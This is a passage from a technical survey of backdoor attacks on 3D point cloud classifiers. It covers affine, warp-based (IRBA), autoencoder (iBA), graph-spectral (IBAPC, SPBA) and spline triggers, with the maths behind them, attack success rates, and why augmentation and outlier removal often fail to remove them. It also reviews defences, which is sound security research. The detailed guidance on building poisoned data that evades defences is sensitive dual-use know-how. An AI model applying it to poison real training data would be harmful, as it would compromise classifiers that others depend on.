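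A matrix that stretches x by 30% and squashes z by 30% has a γ of 0, the same as no change, because the two changes cancel. For a pure rotation by θ about one axis, the two sine terms cancel and γ equals 2cos θ − 2. A 10° turn has a γ of −0.03 and a 90° turn has a γ of −2, so γ is not a true distance, which cannot be negative.

This causes no problem in the published search, because the algorithm only adds positive units of 0.1. For the same reason, the algorithm could not have produced K, which has 0.9 on its diagonal. The problem arises when someone uses γ to compare matrices from different sources.

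Taking absolute values would not fully repair the measure. Adding 0.1 to each diagonal entry of the identity matrix enlarges the object by 10%, which rescaling cancels. Adding 0.3 to a single off-diagonal entry instead narrows a right angle to 73°, yet both matrices have a γ of 0.3. Chamfer and Hausdorff distances compare the point clouds directly. *Good Can Sometimes be Bad* found that NRBdoor stayed closer to the original object than Gao and colleagues' smooth warp on both distances.

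### Can networks learn scaling?

Fan and colleagues steer the search away from the diagonal because they expect networks to "hardly" learn scaling, which they describe as a common operation during feature transformation. They do not report testing this separately. The claim is trivially true for equal scaling followed by rescaling, because rescaling removes the change before the input reaches the network, but it is less clear whether it holds in other cases.

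Some evidence comes from research on "unlearnable" data, which alters a dataset so that a network trained on it without permission performs badly on ordinary data. In *Unlearnable 3D Point Clouds*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) gave each class its own transformation. All the chairs might shrink by one factor and all the tables by another. They trained PointNet on the altered ModelNet10 and tested it on three versions of the test set: one with the same transformations, one with the transformations exchanged between classes, and one with none.

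| Transformation | Same as in training (%) | Exchanged between classes (%) | None (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scaling | 93.8 | 38.2 | 20.8 |
| Shear | 97.9 | 58.4 | 67.8 |
| Rotation | 99.7 | 10.7 | 29.9 |

PointNet trained on clean data scored 89.3% on clean objects. The low scores in the middle column show that the networks trained on altered objects had learned to use the transformation as a clue to the class. They relied on size more than on shear, even though all the scaling factors lay between 0.6 and 0.8. The last column is a less fair comparison for scaling, because the unaltered objects were larger than any in the training data.

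Other networks behaved similarly. Five of them averaged 39.6% accuracy on clean objects after training with class-wise scaling and 64.5% after class-wise shear. 3DGCN, a network designed to ignore size, still scored 89.4% after training on scaled classes. So networks can learn scaling unless their design or the victim's preprocessing removes it.

This evidence has two limits. Wang and colleagues scaled all three axes equally, so a victim could undo the scaling by resizing the objects to a common size. They leave out shifts of the whole object because preprocessing defeats them too easily, but it defeats equal scaling just as easily. Their experiment also differs from a backdoor attack because they altered every training object, so the network never had to classify unaltered objects correctly while learning what the alteration meant.

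Ren, Pan and Liu (2022) tested unequal scaling as a corruption rather than as a backdoor trigger in *Benchmarking and Analyzing Point Cloud Classification under Corruptions*. They stretched each axis of the ModelNet40 test objects by its own random factor, then fitted the result into a unit sphere. The largest factors ranged from 1.6 to 2.0, depending on the severity level. Average accuracy fell only from 92.6% to 90.6% for DGCNN and from 90.7% to 88.1% for PointNet.

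Training probably explains much of this tolerance. *Revisiting Point Cloud Shape Classification with a Simple and Effective Baseline* (Goyal, Law and colleagues, 2021) lists random scaling in the standard training recipes for PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN. According to Ren and colleagues, the DGCNN recipe scales each axis by its own factor between 2/3 and 3/2. By their own description, their test range contains this training range, and 56% to 85% of the test factors fall inside the training range, although they say the two ranges do not overlap.

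Random scaling of this kind should hide a small stretch along the axes. Suppose the attacker squashes 5% of the training objects to 0.9 of their height, and the victim then multiplies every height by a random factor chosen uniformly between 2/3 and 3/2. Clean objects end up at 0.67 to 1.5 times their original height and poisoned ones at 0.6 to 1.35 times. At the trigger's value of 0.9, both kinds are common, and the best possible classifier would give the target label a probability of only 5.5%. To put the trigger's value below the clean range, the attacker would have to squash objects to less than two-thirds of their height.

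Scaling along the axes cannot imitate a shear. A box with edges along the axes keeps its right angles however much the victim stretches it. If the attacker has applied K, the 73° corner stays between 63° and 74° under any combination of factors in the DGCNN range. Even without augmentation, shear may stand out more than unequal scaling. Tables come in many proportions, so a slightly squashed one looks ordinary, while most CAD furniture has square corners. Fan and colleagues' preference for off-diagonal noise therefore makes sense against a victim who uses the DGCNN recipe, even though networks can learn scaling in other settings.

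No published experiment seems to have used unequal scaling alone as a backdoor trigger. NRBdoor mixes it with shear and rotation, Wang and colleagues scale all axes equally, and Ren and colleagues do not poison the training data. A direct test would compare a stretch along the axes with a shear that has the same singular values. It would train the victim model both with and without random scaling.

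## Smooth local warps built from anchor points

In 2022, Gao and colleagues used a weighted local transformation (WLT) as the trigger in an attack they call IRBA, for "imperceptible and robust backdoor attack". WLT adapts to the shape of each object, unlike an affine trigger.

### An augmentation method turned into a trigger

The warp comes from research on data augmentation. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Point Cloud Augmentation with Weighted Local Transformations*, pointed out that rotating, resizing or shifting whole objects never produces an aeroplane with longer wings or a person in a new posture. Their method, PointWOLF, picks a few anchor points on the object, assigns each one a random rotation, scaling and shift, and blends the results. PointWOLF raised PointNet++'s accuracy on cleanly cut ScanObjectNN objects from 86.6% to 89.7%.

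An augmentation has to leave the object recognisable because the altered copy keeps its label. An attacker wants this too, so that a person inspecting a poisoned chair still sees a chair. Networks without a backdoor usually still recognise the warped objects. *Good Can Sometimes be Bad* tried several backdoor triggers as test-time attacks without poisoning. It reports success rates of 9.7% for Gao and colleagues' warp, 19.3% for a 10° rotation and 23.7% for a ball of points. The warp's much higher success after poisoning therefore comes from what the network learns in training.

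Gao and colleagues' attack, IRBA, simplifies PointWOLF by using the same rotation and scale factor at every anchor and leaving out the shift. It also uses more anchors and stronger scaling. For ModelNet40, IRBA uses 16 anchors, a 5° rotation and a scale factor of 5, whereas PointWOLF's defaults are 4 anchors, rotations of up to 10° and scale factors of up to 3.

### How IRBA warps an object

The attacker does the following to each object:

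1. Choose 16 anchors by farthest point sampling. This starts from one point of the cloud, then repeatedly adds the point farthest from all the anchors chosen so far, which spreads the anchors over the object.
2. Make 16 copies of the whole cloud, one per anchor. In copy j, rotate the cloud by R and scale it by s around anchor aⱼ, so that the anchor itself stays in place.
3. For each point x, give copy j a weight that shrinks with the distance from x to aⱼ.
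4. Replace x with the weighted average of its 16 copies.

With points written as columns, copy j sends x to

xʲ = sR(x − aⱼ) + aⱼ

and the weight is a Gaussian function of distance:

wⱼ(x) = exp(−‖x − aⱼ‖² / 2h²)

The bandwidth h sets how far an anchor's influence reaches. Gao and colleagues use h = 0.5, so the weight falls to 61% of its maximum at a distance of 0.5 from an anchor and to 14% at a distance of 1.

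Kim and colleagues blend the copies in this way because the surface could break or different parts could overlap if each transformation applied only inside a fixed neighbourhood of its anchor, with the break occurring at the neighbourhood's boundary. A Gaussian weight never reaches zero, so every anchor has some influence on every point and the influence fades gradually.

Warping a cloud of 1,024 points takes little computation, just 16,384 small transformations and a weighted average. The attacker needs no neural network, whereas Fan and colleagues' search for an affine trigger requires training the victim's network several times.

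### A shorter formula for the same warp

Because every anchor shares the same R and s, the 16 copies collapse into one expression. Divide each weight by the sum of all the weights, so that they add up to 1, and call the results λⱼ. Let ā(x) be the weighted mean of the anchors as seen from x:

ā(x) = Σ λⱼaⱼ

The blended point is then

x′ = Σ λⱼ[sR(x − aⱼ) + aⱼ] = sRx − sRā(x) + ā(x)

Subtracting x gives its displacement:

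x′ − x = (sR − I)(x − ā(x))

A point therefore moves in proportion to its distance from ā(x), the weighted mean of the anchors around it. If anchors surround the point evenly, ā(x) is close to x and the point hardly moves. A point at the tip of a wing has anchors on only one side, so it moves further.

The supplement to *Point Cloud Augmentation with Weighted Local Transformations* (2021) writes the original augmentation as a matrix and a shift for each point, both of which vary across the object. IRBA applies the same matrix, sR, to every point and varies only the shift, (I − sR)ā(x). The shift's dependence on position makes the transformation nonlinear.

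To find how much the warp stretches the object locally, one needs the rate at which ā(x) changes as x moves. For Gaussian weights this is C(x)/h², where C(x) is the weighted covariance matrix of the anchors, a measure of how widely they spread around ā(x). The local stretch is then

I + (sR − I)(I − C(x)/h²)

In directions where the nearby anchors hardly spread, C(x) is close to zero and the object is stretched by almost the full factor s. Where they spread about as widely as the bandwidth, C(x)/h² is close to 1 and there is almost no stretch.

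### A worked example in one dimension

Take a line with anchors at −0.5 and 0.5, a bandwidth of 0.5, a scale of 1.2 and no rotation. The ratio of the right anchor's weight to the left anchor's weight is exp(4x), which gives

ā(x) = 0.5 × (e⁴ˣ − 1)/(e⁴ˣ + 1) = 0.5 tanh(2x)

The new position is x′ = x + 0.2(x − ā(x)), and the local stretch is 1 + 0.2 tanh²(2x).

| Original position | Weighted anchor mean | New position | Local stretch |
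|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.231 | 0.254 | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.381 | 0.524 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 0.482 | 1.104 | 1.19 |

The middle keeps its scale, while the stretch approaches 1.2 far from the centre. The point at 0.5 is an anchor, so the copy centred on it leaves it in place, but the copy centred on the other anchor moves it outwards.

If the line runs from −1 to 1 and the victim rescales it to its original length, the point at 0.5 ends up at 0.475. Rescaling cancels the overall enlargement but not the difference in enlargement between the middle and the ends.

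### What the bandwidth changes

With a very large bandwidth, every anchor has nearly the same weight everywhere. The weighted mean ā(x) becomes the ordinary mean of the anchors, ā, and the warp becomes

x′ = ā + sR(x − ā)

This applies one rotation and one scaling to the whole object. In the example, the scaling multiplies every point's coordinates by 1.2. Rescaling then removes the enlargement, leaving only the rotation.

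With a very small bandwidth, each point follows its nearest anchor. If h falls to 0.1 in the example, the weighted mean becomes 0.5 tanh(50x), which jumps from nearly −0.5 to nearly 0.5 over a short distance. The point at 0.02 moves to −0.052 and the point at −0.02 moves to 0.052, so they swap sides and the two halves of the line overlap in the middle. A scale below 1 would leave a gap between the halves, and a rotation would separate them sideways.

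Kim and colleagues prove that the warp is smooth if the weights and the local transformations are smooth, but a smooth map can still fold back on itself. In the example with a scale of 1.2, the line folds when the bandwidth h is below about 0.20. With a scale of 5, it folds below about 0.45, so IRBA's default bandwidth of 0.5 would be only slightly above the folding threshold if an object had only these two anchors.

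One such failure appears in PointWOLF's supplement, which compares 20 combinations of anchor count and bandwidth on ScanObjectNN. With two anchors and a bandwidth of 0.1, the accuracy of PointNet++ fell to 76.9%, almost ten points lower than without PointWOLF. All the other combinations improved on that baseline. *Point Cloud Augmentation with Weighted Local Transformations* attributes the bad result to the extreme contrast between the two anchors' influence, which sometimes produced unrealistic shapes. PointWOLF can soften such cases by mixing the warped cloud with the original when the warped one is too hard for a classifier. IRBA has no equivalent step, so its attacker has to choose safe settings in advance.

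### Does a scale of 5 mean five times larger?

IRBA's default scale, s = 5, probably enlarges each of the 16 copies fivefold, and the cloud is then rescaled. Without the rescaling, this factor would seem far too large for an imperceptible trigger.

Gao and colleagues test a defence that imitates the warp, using scales from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10. Starting the range at 1 makes sense for a factor, since multiplying by 1 changes nothing. *Good Can Sometimes be Bad* also calls s a scaling factor and sets it to 5. According to PointWOLF's supplement, normalisation came after the warp, which would let an attacker use a large factor without leaving a giant object in the dataset.

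The effect of the bandwidth provides a further check. Consider a thin straight rod from −1 to 1, with 16 anchors evenly spaced along its centre line, a scale of 5 and no rotation. The warp multiplies the rod's thickness by 5, because the anchors do not spread in that direction. It stretches the length by less:

| Bandwidth h | End of the rod before rescaling | Thickness after rescaling to the original length |
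|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.17 | 4.3 times the original |
| 0.5 | 2.43 | 2.1 times the original |
| 1 | 3.77 | 1.3 times the original |
| Very large | 5.00 | Unchanged |

A larger bandwidth takes the rod further from its original shape without rescaling, but closer to it with rescaling. Gao and colleagues found that the Chamfer distance between clean and poisoned clouds fell as the bandwidth grew, which fits only the rescaled version.

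A later measurement rules out a fivefold warp without rescaling. *Good Can Sometimes be Bad* used the same four settings on ModelNet40 objects inside a unit cube and measured a Hausdorff distance of 0.087. If the rod were as long as the cube and were not rescaled after the warp, its ends would be about 1.4 units from the original object.

Rescaling also limits how much an attacker can change the shape by increasing the scale s. At a bandwidth of 0.5, the rod becomes 1.5 times as thick with a scale of 2, 2.1 times with 5 and 2.3 times with 8. No scale can make it more than 2.8 times as thick.

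The rod helps explain what a network could learn from the trigger, which thickens thin parts relative to the object's length. This resembles unequal scaling, except that the direction follows the object's shape. Even doubling the thickness of a thin rod moves its surface very little. Round objects change shape less. If anchors cover a sphere evenly, the scaling enlarges it uniformly, and rescaling restores it.

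The effect also depends on the coordinate frame, because h is a fixed length. The rod spans two units inside a unit ball but one inside a unit cube. At h = 0.5, the warp makes the rod 2.1 times as thick in the ball and 1.3 times as thick in the cube. Two papers can therefore report identical IRBA settings but test triggers of different strength.

### Each object gets its own anchors

Gao and colleagues describe the anchors as fixed, but their algorithm selects them separately for each sample. These would be different attacks, because a point at a given position would always move the same way before rescaling if every object had the same anchor coordinates, whereas with separately selected anchors its movement would depend on the rest of the object.

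The algorithm's version is more plausible, because farthest point sampling selects anchors from the points of a particular cloud, and PointWOLF applies it to each input. Gao and colleagues also say that their poisoned samples have unique transformations. Later researchers understood the attack in the same way. *iBA* describes local coordinate systems centred on the sampled points and calls the trigger sample-specific, and so do Feng and colleagues. The number of anchors, the angle, the scale and the bandwidth stay fixed from one object to the next.

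Farthest point sampling also adds some randomness. Kim and colleagues start it from a randomly chosen point, so warping the same chair twice can give slightly different results. The attacker does not need to reproduce an exact displacement after deployment, as long as the network has learned what the warped shapes have in common.

IRBA's success therefore counts against Xiang and colleagues' view that a good trigger should look the same in every poisoned sample.

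### Success on undefended networks

Gao and colleagues tested IRBA on the same four networks and three datasets that Li and colleagues had used for rotation. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the ASR, measured only on test objects from outside the target class, ranged from 90.5% to 99.2% over the twelve combinations. Clean accuracy fell by less than three points on average.

The choice of target class made little difference. Gao and colleagues repeated the attack on PointNet++ with the first three classes of each dataset as targets. The attack success rate ranged from 94.6%, for "bed" in ModelNet40, to 99.6%, for "chair" in ModelNet10.

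The warp has no advantage over simpler triggers when the victim leaves the data unchanged. On ModelNet10 with PointNet++, its attack success rate was 98.1%, compared with 98.3% for a 10° rotation and 100% for a ball of points. An attacker would choose the warp because it also works after outlier removal and moderate rotation augmentation.

The warp turns the object as well as bending it, so success rates measured without a defense don't reveal which change the network uses. In the rod example, adding a 5° rotation about an axis perpendicular to the rod turns the halfway points by 3.0° and the ends by 3.7°, so the rod bends slightly but mostly turns as a whole. A plain turn of only 2.5° already works as a trigger on most aligned objects, so a network could learn much of IRBA's trigger from orientation alone. The warp still works when the victim rotates the training data, which is better evidence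 that networks also learn the change in shape.

### Making the trigger stronger or weaker

IRBA needs a fairly high poisoning rate. Its ASR climbed as the rate rose towards 8%, and above 10% it exceeded 95% on all three datasets. Li and colleagues' rotation still worked well at rates of 3% and below. This may be because a network needs more examples to learn what many different warps have in common than to learn a single repeated rotation. But the two experiments came from different papers, so they do not isolate that cause.

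Fewer anchors gave a higher ASR on all three datasets. Gao and colleagues attribute this to each transformation acting within a more limited neighbourhood and deforming the object irregularly. The displacement formula supports this explanation. When anchors are dense, most points on a long part have anchors on both sides, so ā(x) stays near x. With few anchors, many points are far from their weighted mean. In an extreme case, a line from −1 to 1 has only two anchors, one at each end. IRBA's default scale and bandwidth would then move the point at 0.25 to −1.80 before rescaling, well past the opposite end of the original line. A network would easily learn a trigger this large, but a person would probably notice it.

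On ModelNet10, a weak warp with an angle of 2° and a scale of 2 still reached an ASR of 90%, and the ASR passed 99% when both values exceeded 8. Gao and colleagues warn that larger values deform the object more severely, so the defaults of 5° and 5 make the change less visible, with a slightly lower ASR than larger values would give.

A wider bandwidth lowered the ASR. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the smaller difference between clean and poisoned clouds, which makes them harder to tell apart. As the bandwidth grows, the trigger also loses its local deformation and approaches a plain 5° rotation. This rotation still works on aligned data, but it would be an orientation trigger and therefore vulnerable to random rotation.

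One set of values may not suit every object. *Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds* (2024) argues that IRBA has trouble staying imperceptible on more complex point clouds. This is plausible for objects with many slender parts, since a bandwidth of 0.5 is much wider than a chair leg and the warp thickens each leg. *iBA* criticizes the attack for depending on careful manual design. The attacker has to balance four interacting settings and can't tell in advance from the warp or its formula which combination a network will learn and a person will overlook.

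## Deformations made by trained networks and in the frequency domain

An attacker can optimise the warp instead of setting anchors, angles and bandwidths by hand. *Poisoning MorphNet for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack to Point Clouds* (2021) describes an early attempt at this. Its network, MorphNet, alters each object differently while the object's label stays correct. One training loss keeps the altered object close to the original, another pushes a classifier towards the target label, and a third suppresses isolated points, which a denoising filter would delete.

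### The errors of an autoencoder

Bian, Tian and Liu took a simpler route in *iBA*, which does not train the trigger against a classifier at all. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an object into a short code and then rebuilds the object from that code, and they use its reconstruction errors as the trigger. The attacker treats each object as follows:

1. The encoder compresses the 1,024 points into a code of 512 numbers.
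2. The decoder starts from a fixed, flat grid of points and uses the code to fold it into the object's shape.
3. The attacker replaces the original cloud with the folded one and changes its label to the target label.

A sheet folded into the shape of a chair has grid-like textures, distortions and noise, and it reproduces thin parts such as legs badly. These errors differ from object to object but have enough in common for a classifier to learn them.

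iBA replaces the points instead of moving them, but it still belongs with the transformation triggers because the new points lie on a slightly deformed version of the same object, with no extra cluster beside it.

### Blending the original and the rebuilt shape

An attacker can halve the strength of a warp by moving each point half as far. This doesn't work for iBA, because the points in the rebuilt cloud don't correspond to particular points in the original. Bian and colleagues therefore blend the two surfaces instead of the points, using spherical harmonics. These are wave patterns on a sphere, the counterpart of sines and cosines on a line.

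They look outwards from the centre of the object and record, for each direction that contains a point, how far that point lies from a unit sphere. They write this function as a sum of spherical harmonics up to order 100, do the same for the rebuilt cloud, and mix the two sets of coefficients:

cₜ = (1 − t)c₀ + tc₁

Here c₀ and c₁ are the coefficients of the original and rebuilt clouds, and t sets the strength. The mixed coefficients describe an intermediate surface. To turn this surface back into points, the method takes a share 1 − t of the directions from the original cloud and a share t from the rebuilt one, and places a point on the surface in each direction.

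The method can lose points on hollow objects, because the function keeps only one of two points that lie in the same direction, such as those on the inner and outer walls of a cup. Mixing the directions can also leave the points unevenly spaced.

By default, iBA sets t = 1, which skips this step and uses the rebuilt cloud directly, so the main results measure only the autoencoder's errors. A weaker blend, with a strength of 0.4, was already enough for an effective attack on PointNet++ and DGCNN on ModelNet10.

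### iBA's success by network

Bian and colleagues poisoned only 2% of the training data, or about 197 objects on ModelNet40. Besides the usual four networks, they attacked PCT, a transformer for point clouds. They also ran the 10° rotation and the smooth warp from IRBA at the same poisoning rate:

| Network | Rotation, ModelNet40 ASR (%) | IRBA, ModelNet40 ASR (%) | iBA, ModelNet40 ASR (%) | iBA, ModelNet10 ASR (%) | iBA, ShapeNetPart ASR (%) |
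|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 78.2 | 81.3 | 82.0 | 81.3 | 94.6 |
| PointNet++ | 91.3 | 95.4 | 99.7 | 100 | 99.7 |
| DGCNN | 82.0 | 81.9 | 99.6 | 99.5 | 99.6 |
| PCT | 81.7 | 74.2 | 98.8 | 99.1 | 99.7 |
| PointCNN | 82.9 | 77.0 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |

Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.1 points. On every network except PointNet, iBA succeeded almost every time.

The low poisoning rate explains part of iBA's lead. At a rate of 10%, Feng and colleagues measured an ASR of 92.4% to 98.3% for IRBA on ModelNet40, though they did not test iBA. Bian and colleagues' clearest result is that iBA needs few poisoned samples. Against DGCNN on ModelNet10, it kept a high ASR at a poisoning rate of 1%, while the rotation and IRBA became much weaker.

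### iBA under augmentation

To test augmentation, Bian and colleagues trained DGCNN on ModelNet10 with one random change at a time:

| Random change during training | iBA's ASR (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 99.5 |
| Rotation of up to 10° about the z-axis | 100 |
| Rotation of up to 10° about all three axes | 100 |
| Scaling by 0.95 to 1.05 | 99.8 |
| Shift of up to 0.05 along each axis | 100 |
| Removal of up to 20% of the points | 99.3 |
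| Small random noise on every point | 99.6 |

Rotating an object also rotates its grid-like texture, which the network can still detect just as easily. The same holds for shifting and resizing. However, these tests are mild. The standard DGCNN recipe, for example, scales objects over a far wider range. Bian and colleagues also ran the tests on a network that iBA attacks easily, so the results don't show how well the weaker attack on PointNet would withstand them.

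Two defences designed for attacks on trained models had more effect. A method that denoises each cloud and then adds points lowered the ASR to 89.7%, and a filter that removes fine detail lowered it to 88.3%.

A more effective defence uses an autoencoder, as the attack does. The victim passes the whole training set through it and keeps the labels. This damages the original trigger. If the victim's autoencoder resembles the attacker's, it also adds similar errors to thousands of correctly labelled objects, so these errors no longer predict the target label.

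| What the victim applies to the training set | Clean accuracy (%) | iBA's ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IRBA's warp | 91.6 | 96.9 |
| A diffusion autoencoder | 93.4 | 21.6 |
| iBA at half strength | 88.9 | 18.0 |
| iBA at full strength | 76.3 | 2.1 |

Diffusion autoencoders rebuild shapes by gradually removing noise, and they do so more accurately than folding autoencoders. The same diffusion autoencoder cut the ASR to 2.8% for the rotation and 6.5% for IRBA, so the victim doesn't need to know the exact attack. However, it cut the ASR only to 57.8% for a ball of points. Bian and colleagues trained this autoencoder on clean data. They suggest that a victim without such an autoencoder could train one on the poisoned dataset, which may still weaken the attack, but they did not test this. A downloaded autoencoder could itself carry a backdoor of the kind that Yang and colleagues studied.

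### What a graph frequency is

The graph Fourier transform splits the coordinates of a point cloud into patterns that change slowly or quickly from one point to its neighbours, much as the ordinary Fourier transform splits a sound into slow and fast vibrations.

First, link each point to its nearest neighbours, usually ten. Let A be the matrix with a 1 for every linked pair and a 0 elsewhere, and let D be the diagonal matrix that counts each point's links. The graph Laplacian is

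L = D − A

Each eigenvector u of L assigns one number to every point. If u has length 1, its eigenvalue is the sum of (uᵢ − uⱼ)² over all linked pairs. The eigenvalue is therefore small when linked points have similar numbers, which is a low-frequency pattern, and large when their numbers differ greatly.

Put the eigenvectors side by side in a matrix U. The transform and its inverse are then

X̂ = UᵀX and X = UX̂

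If an attacker adds changes ξ to the coefficients X̂ and transforms back, the result is X + Uξ. Each changed coefficient moves many points, in a pattern that follows the object's graph. Because the columns of U are perpendicular and have length 1, the sum of the squared movements equals the sum of the squared entries of ξ, regardless of which frequencies the attacker changes.

Three points on a line, at 0, 1 and 2, make a small example. Link the middle point to both ends and add 0.1 to one coefficient at a time:

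| Pattern | Eigenvalue | Movement of the three points |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1)/√3 | 0 | 0.058, 0.058, 0.058 |
| (1, 0, −1)/√2 | 1 | 0.071, 0, −0.071 |
| (1, −2, 1)/√6 | 3 | 0.041, −0.082, 0.041 |

The lowest frequency shifts the whole line, which centring cancels. The next one shortens the line, which rescaling cancels. The highest frequency moves the middle point relative to its neighbours, and neither step removes this change. In a full cloud of 1,024 points, low frequencies describe the silhouette, middle ones the local shape, and high ones fine detail and noise.

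Graph frequencies may also explain why iBA does worse on PointNet. Bian and colleagues compared the graph frequencies of clean and triggered objects and found that IRBA mostly changes low frequencies and iBA middle ones. When they replaced the folding autoencoder with the diffusion one, the errors moved towards high frequencies. ASR on ModelNet10 stayed at 94.3% for PointNet++ and 97.9% for DGCNN but fell to 4.3% for PointNet. PointNet processes each point separately before pooling, so it has little ability to detect fine differences between neighbours. The frequency comparison is rough, because a rebuilt cloud has a different graph from the original, so their eigenvectors do not match one for one.

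### Triggers that alter graph frequencies

*Exploring the Devil in Graph Spectral Domain for 3D Point Cloud Attacks* (2022) used this transform to fool trained networks at test time. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Cloud Classifier in Graph Spectral Domain* (2024), by Fan, He and colleagues, the group behind NRBdoor, then used it to build a backdoor called IBAPC. The attack transforms the whole cloud, changes its coefficients and transforms it back, which spreads the deformation over the global structure and the individual points. During training, the attacker alternates between adjusting the trigger while the victim's network stays fixed and adjusting the network.

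Feng and colleagues ran IBAPC again at a poisoning rate of 10%. Its ASR was 91.6% to 96.6% on ModelNet40 and 95.4% to 98.5% on ShapeNetPart, similar to the rates for rotation and IRBA in the same experiments. IBAPC's advantage is that it deforms the point clouds less.

Their own attack, SPBA, applies the same idea to small patches. It takes 32 points spread over the object, groups each with nearby points into a patch of 32, and changes the frequencies of the 16 patches where a change should be hardest to see. To find these, it first estimates the curvature at each point x from its ten nearest neighbours q and the direction n perpendicular to the surface:

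C(x) = average of |(q − x) · n| / ‖q − x‖

This is zero on a flat surface, where all neighbours lie at right angles to n. SPBA then measures how much C varies among neighbouring points. A flat tabletop and a perfectly smooth, evenly sampled ball both score zero, because the curvature of each is the same everywhere. Edges, corners and leaves score highly.

All patches share one trigger, a 32 × 3 table of coefficient changes. During training, SPBA optimises the trigger to produce the target label while penalising large movements of the points. The ASR was 96.9% to 98.0% on ModelNet40 and 98.3% to 99.2% on ShapeNetPart. Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.4 percentage points.

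Selecting the patches carefully raised the average ASR on ModelNet40 only slightly, from 96.4% with random patches to 97.6%. A single patch, about 3% of the points, still gave an ASR of 97.4% on PointNet++. Using 16 patches mainly makes the change smaller at any one place, and it reduced the Chamfer distance by about a third compared with one patch.

Random noise was the only augmentation that noticeably weakened either attack. On PointNet++, it lowered SPBA's ASR from 98.0% to 95.0% and IBAPC's from 95.6% to 91.7%. Rotations of up to 10° lowered SPBA's ASR by less than one percentage point and did not lower IBAPC's.

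Feng and colleagues also report that SPBA needs 98.4% less computation than IBAPC to apply the trigger, with 14.7 million operations instead of 939.7 million for a batch of 64 objects. Multiplying by Uᵀ and then by U accounts for about 12.6 million of SPBA's operations and 805 million of IBAPC's, so the counts probably leave out finding the eigenvectors. The computation for that step grows roughly with the cube of the number of points, so sixteen patches of 32 points should need about 2,000 times less than one cloud of 1,024. The real reduction is therefore probably larger than the reported one.

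### Splines, and who controls training

3TPS, which L. Feng and three co-workers published in *The Computer Journal* in 2023, trains a smooth warp called a thin-plate spline. The method has a precedent in images. *WaNet* (2021) explains that a spline takes a set of control points, each with an old and a new position, and fills in a smooth movement for everything between them. The standard form in three dimensions is

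x′ = a + Bx + Σ wⱼ‖x − cⱼ‖

The vector a shifts the object, and the matrix B rotates, stretches or shears it. The weights wⱼ bend it around the control points cⱼ, and if they are all zero, the spline reduces to an affine map. IRBA also warps the object around chosen points. Its attacker sets the strength of the warp by hand, whereas 3TPS learns the deformation.

According to *iBA*, 3TPS assumes that the attacker can modify the victim's network or even the training process. SPBA makes the same kind of assumption, and *STONE* notes that IBAPC is not a black-box attack. Such an attacker has much more power than one who can only contribute a few samples to a dataset. The assumption is realistic for a company that outsources its training or downloads a finished model, but not for one that trains its own network on data from strangers.

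Their success rates are therefore not directly comparable with those of rotation, IRBA or iBA. Feng and colleagues report a higher average ASR for SPBA than for IRBA, but SPBA's network was trained together with its trigger. The result does not establish that the finished trigger would work equally well if someone else trained a new network on the poisoned samples.

### Moving points along the surface

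Two newer attacks change where the points lie on the surface more than they change the surface itself. *Affinity Backdoor Attacks in Point Clouds* (Gao, Xia and Pan, 2025) introduced the affinity backdoor attack (ABA). *STONE* describes ABA as using similarities between classes to guide how it shifts points along tangent planes, the flat planes that touch the surface at each point. On a sphere of radius 1, moving a point by 0.05 along its tangent plane lifts it about 0.001 off the surface. However, ABA works only for certain source classes.

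UAtt3D, the attack in *Good Can Sometimes be Bad*, spaces the points more evenly over an approximation of the surface, then fine-tunes the result. Most attacks try to move points as little as possible, but UAtt3D moves most of them and relies on the cloud looking tidier than before. The attacker designs the trigger using a surrogate, a network that stands in for the victim's. With DGCNN as both surrogate and victim and 5% of the data poisoned, the ASR on ModelNet40 was 92.1%, and it stayed between 91.8% and 92.8% under rotation, noise, scaling and shifts.

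Resampling disturbs the even spacing, but it doesn't reliably remove such a trigger. *Good Can Sometimes be Bad* tested four resampling methods. On DGCNN, the ASR stayed above 93% with all four. On PointNet++, it stayed above 98% with three of them, but adding points halfway between existing ones lowered it to 66.2%. The trigger therefore doesn't depend on perfectly even spacing, but how well it survives resampling depends on the network.

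### How the methods differ

| Attack | Is the change the same for every object? | What the attacker needs | Does each point keep its counterpart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| iBA | No | Access to the dataset and an autoencoder | No |
| 3TPS | Yes, if the control points and weights stay fixed | Control of training | Yes |
| IBAPC | Same coefficient changes, different movements | Control of training | Yes |
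| SPBA | Same coefficient changes in each patch, different movements | Control of training | Yes |
| UAtt3D | No | Access to the dataset and a surrogate classifier | Not necessarily |

The question in the second column has no simple answer for the two frequency attacks. The attacker adds the same ξ every time, but the points move by Uξ, and U depends on the object. Even two identical patches can move in opposite directions, because an eigenvector is still valid when its sign is flipped, and the software may return either version. A network that learns the trigger must therefore recognise a kind of surface disturbance rather than a fixed set of movements.

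iBA stands out in the third column. Its attacker needs neither the victim's network nor a surrogate classifier, which makes it the most practical of these attacks for someone who can only contribute data. In exchange, the attacker loses the link between old and new points. That link matters when points carry other information, such as the reflection intensity that a laser scanner records or the part labels in ShapeNetPart. IBAPC and SPBA can leave those values attached to the points they move, while an iBA attacker would have to assign them again to a completely new cloud.

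## Why outlier removal leaves these triggers in place

Gao and colleagues count statistical outlier removal (SOR), the filter that deletes points unusually far from their neighbours, among the common steps for cleaning point clouds, so a victim may run it without suspecting an attack. The version in the Point Cloud Library, an open-source toolkit for 3D data, goes through the cloud twice:

1. For each point xᵢ, find its k nearest neighbours and compute the average distance to them, dᵢ. This is the point's score.
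2. Compute the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of all the scores, and delete every point whose score exceeds a threshold.

*On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* (2020) writes the threshold as

μ + ασ

The victim chooses k and α. If the scores followed a bell curve, SOR would delete about 16% of the points at α = 1 and about 31% at α = 0.5. Gao and colleagues use a variant that has no threshold and always deletes the 100 highest-scoring points.

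### How a transformation changes the scores

A rotation preserves the distances between an object's points, so each point keeps its neighbours and score, and μ and σ don't change. SOR therefore deletes the same points it would have deleted from the unrotated object.

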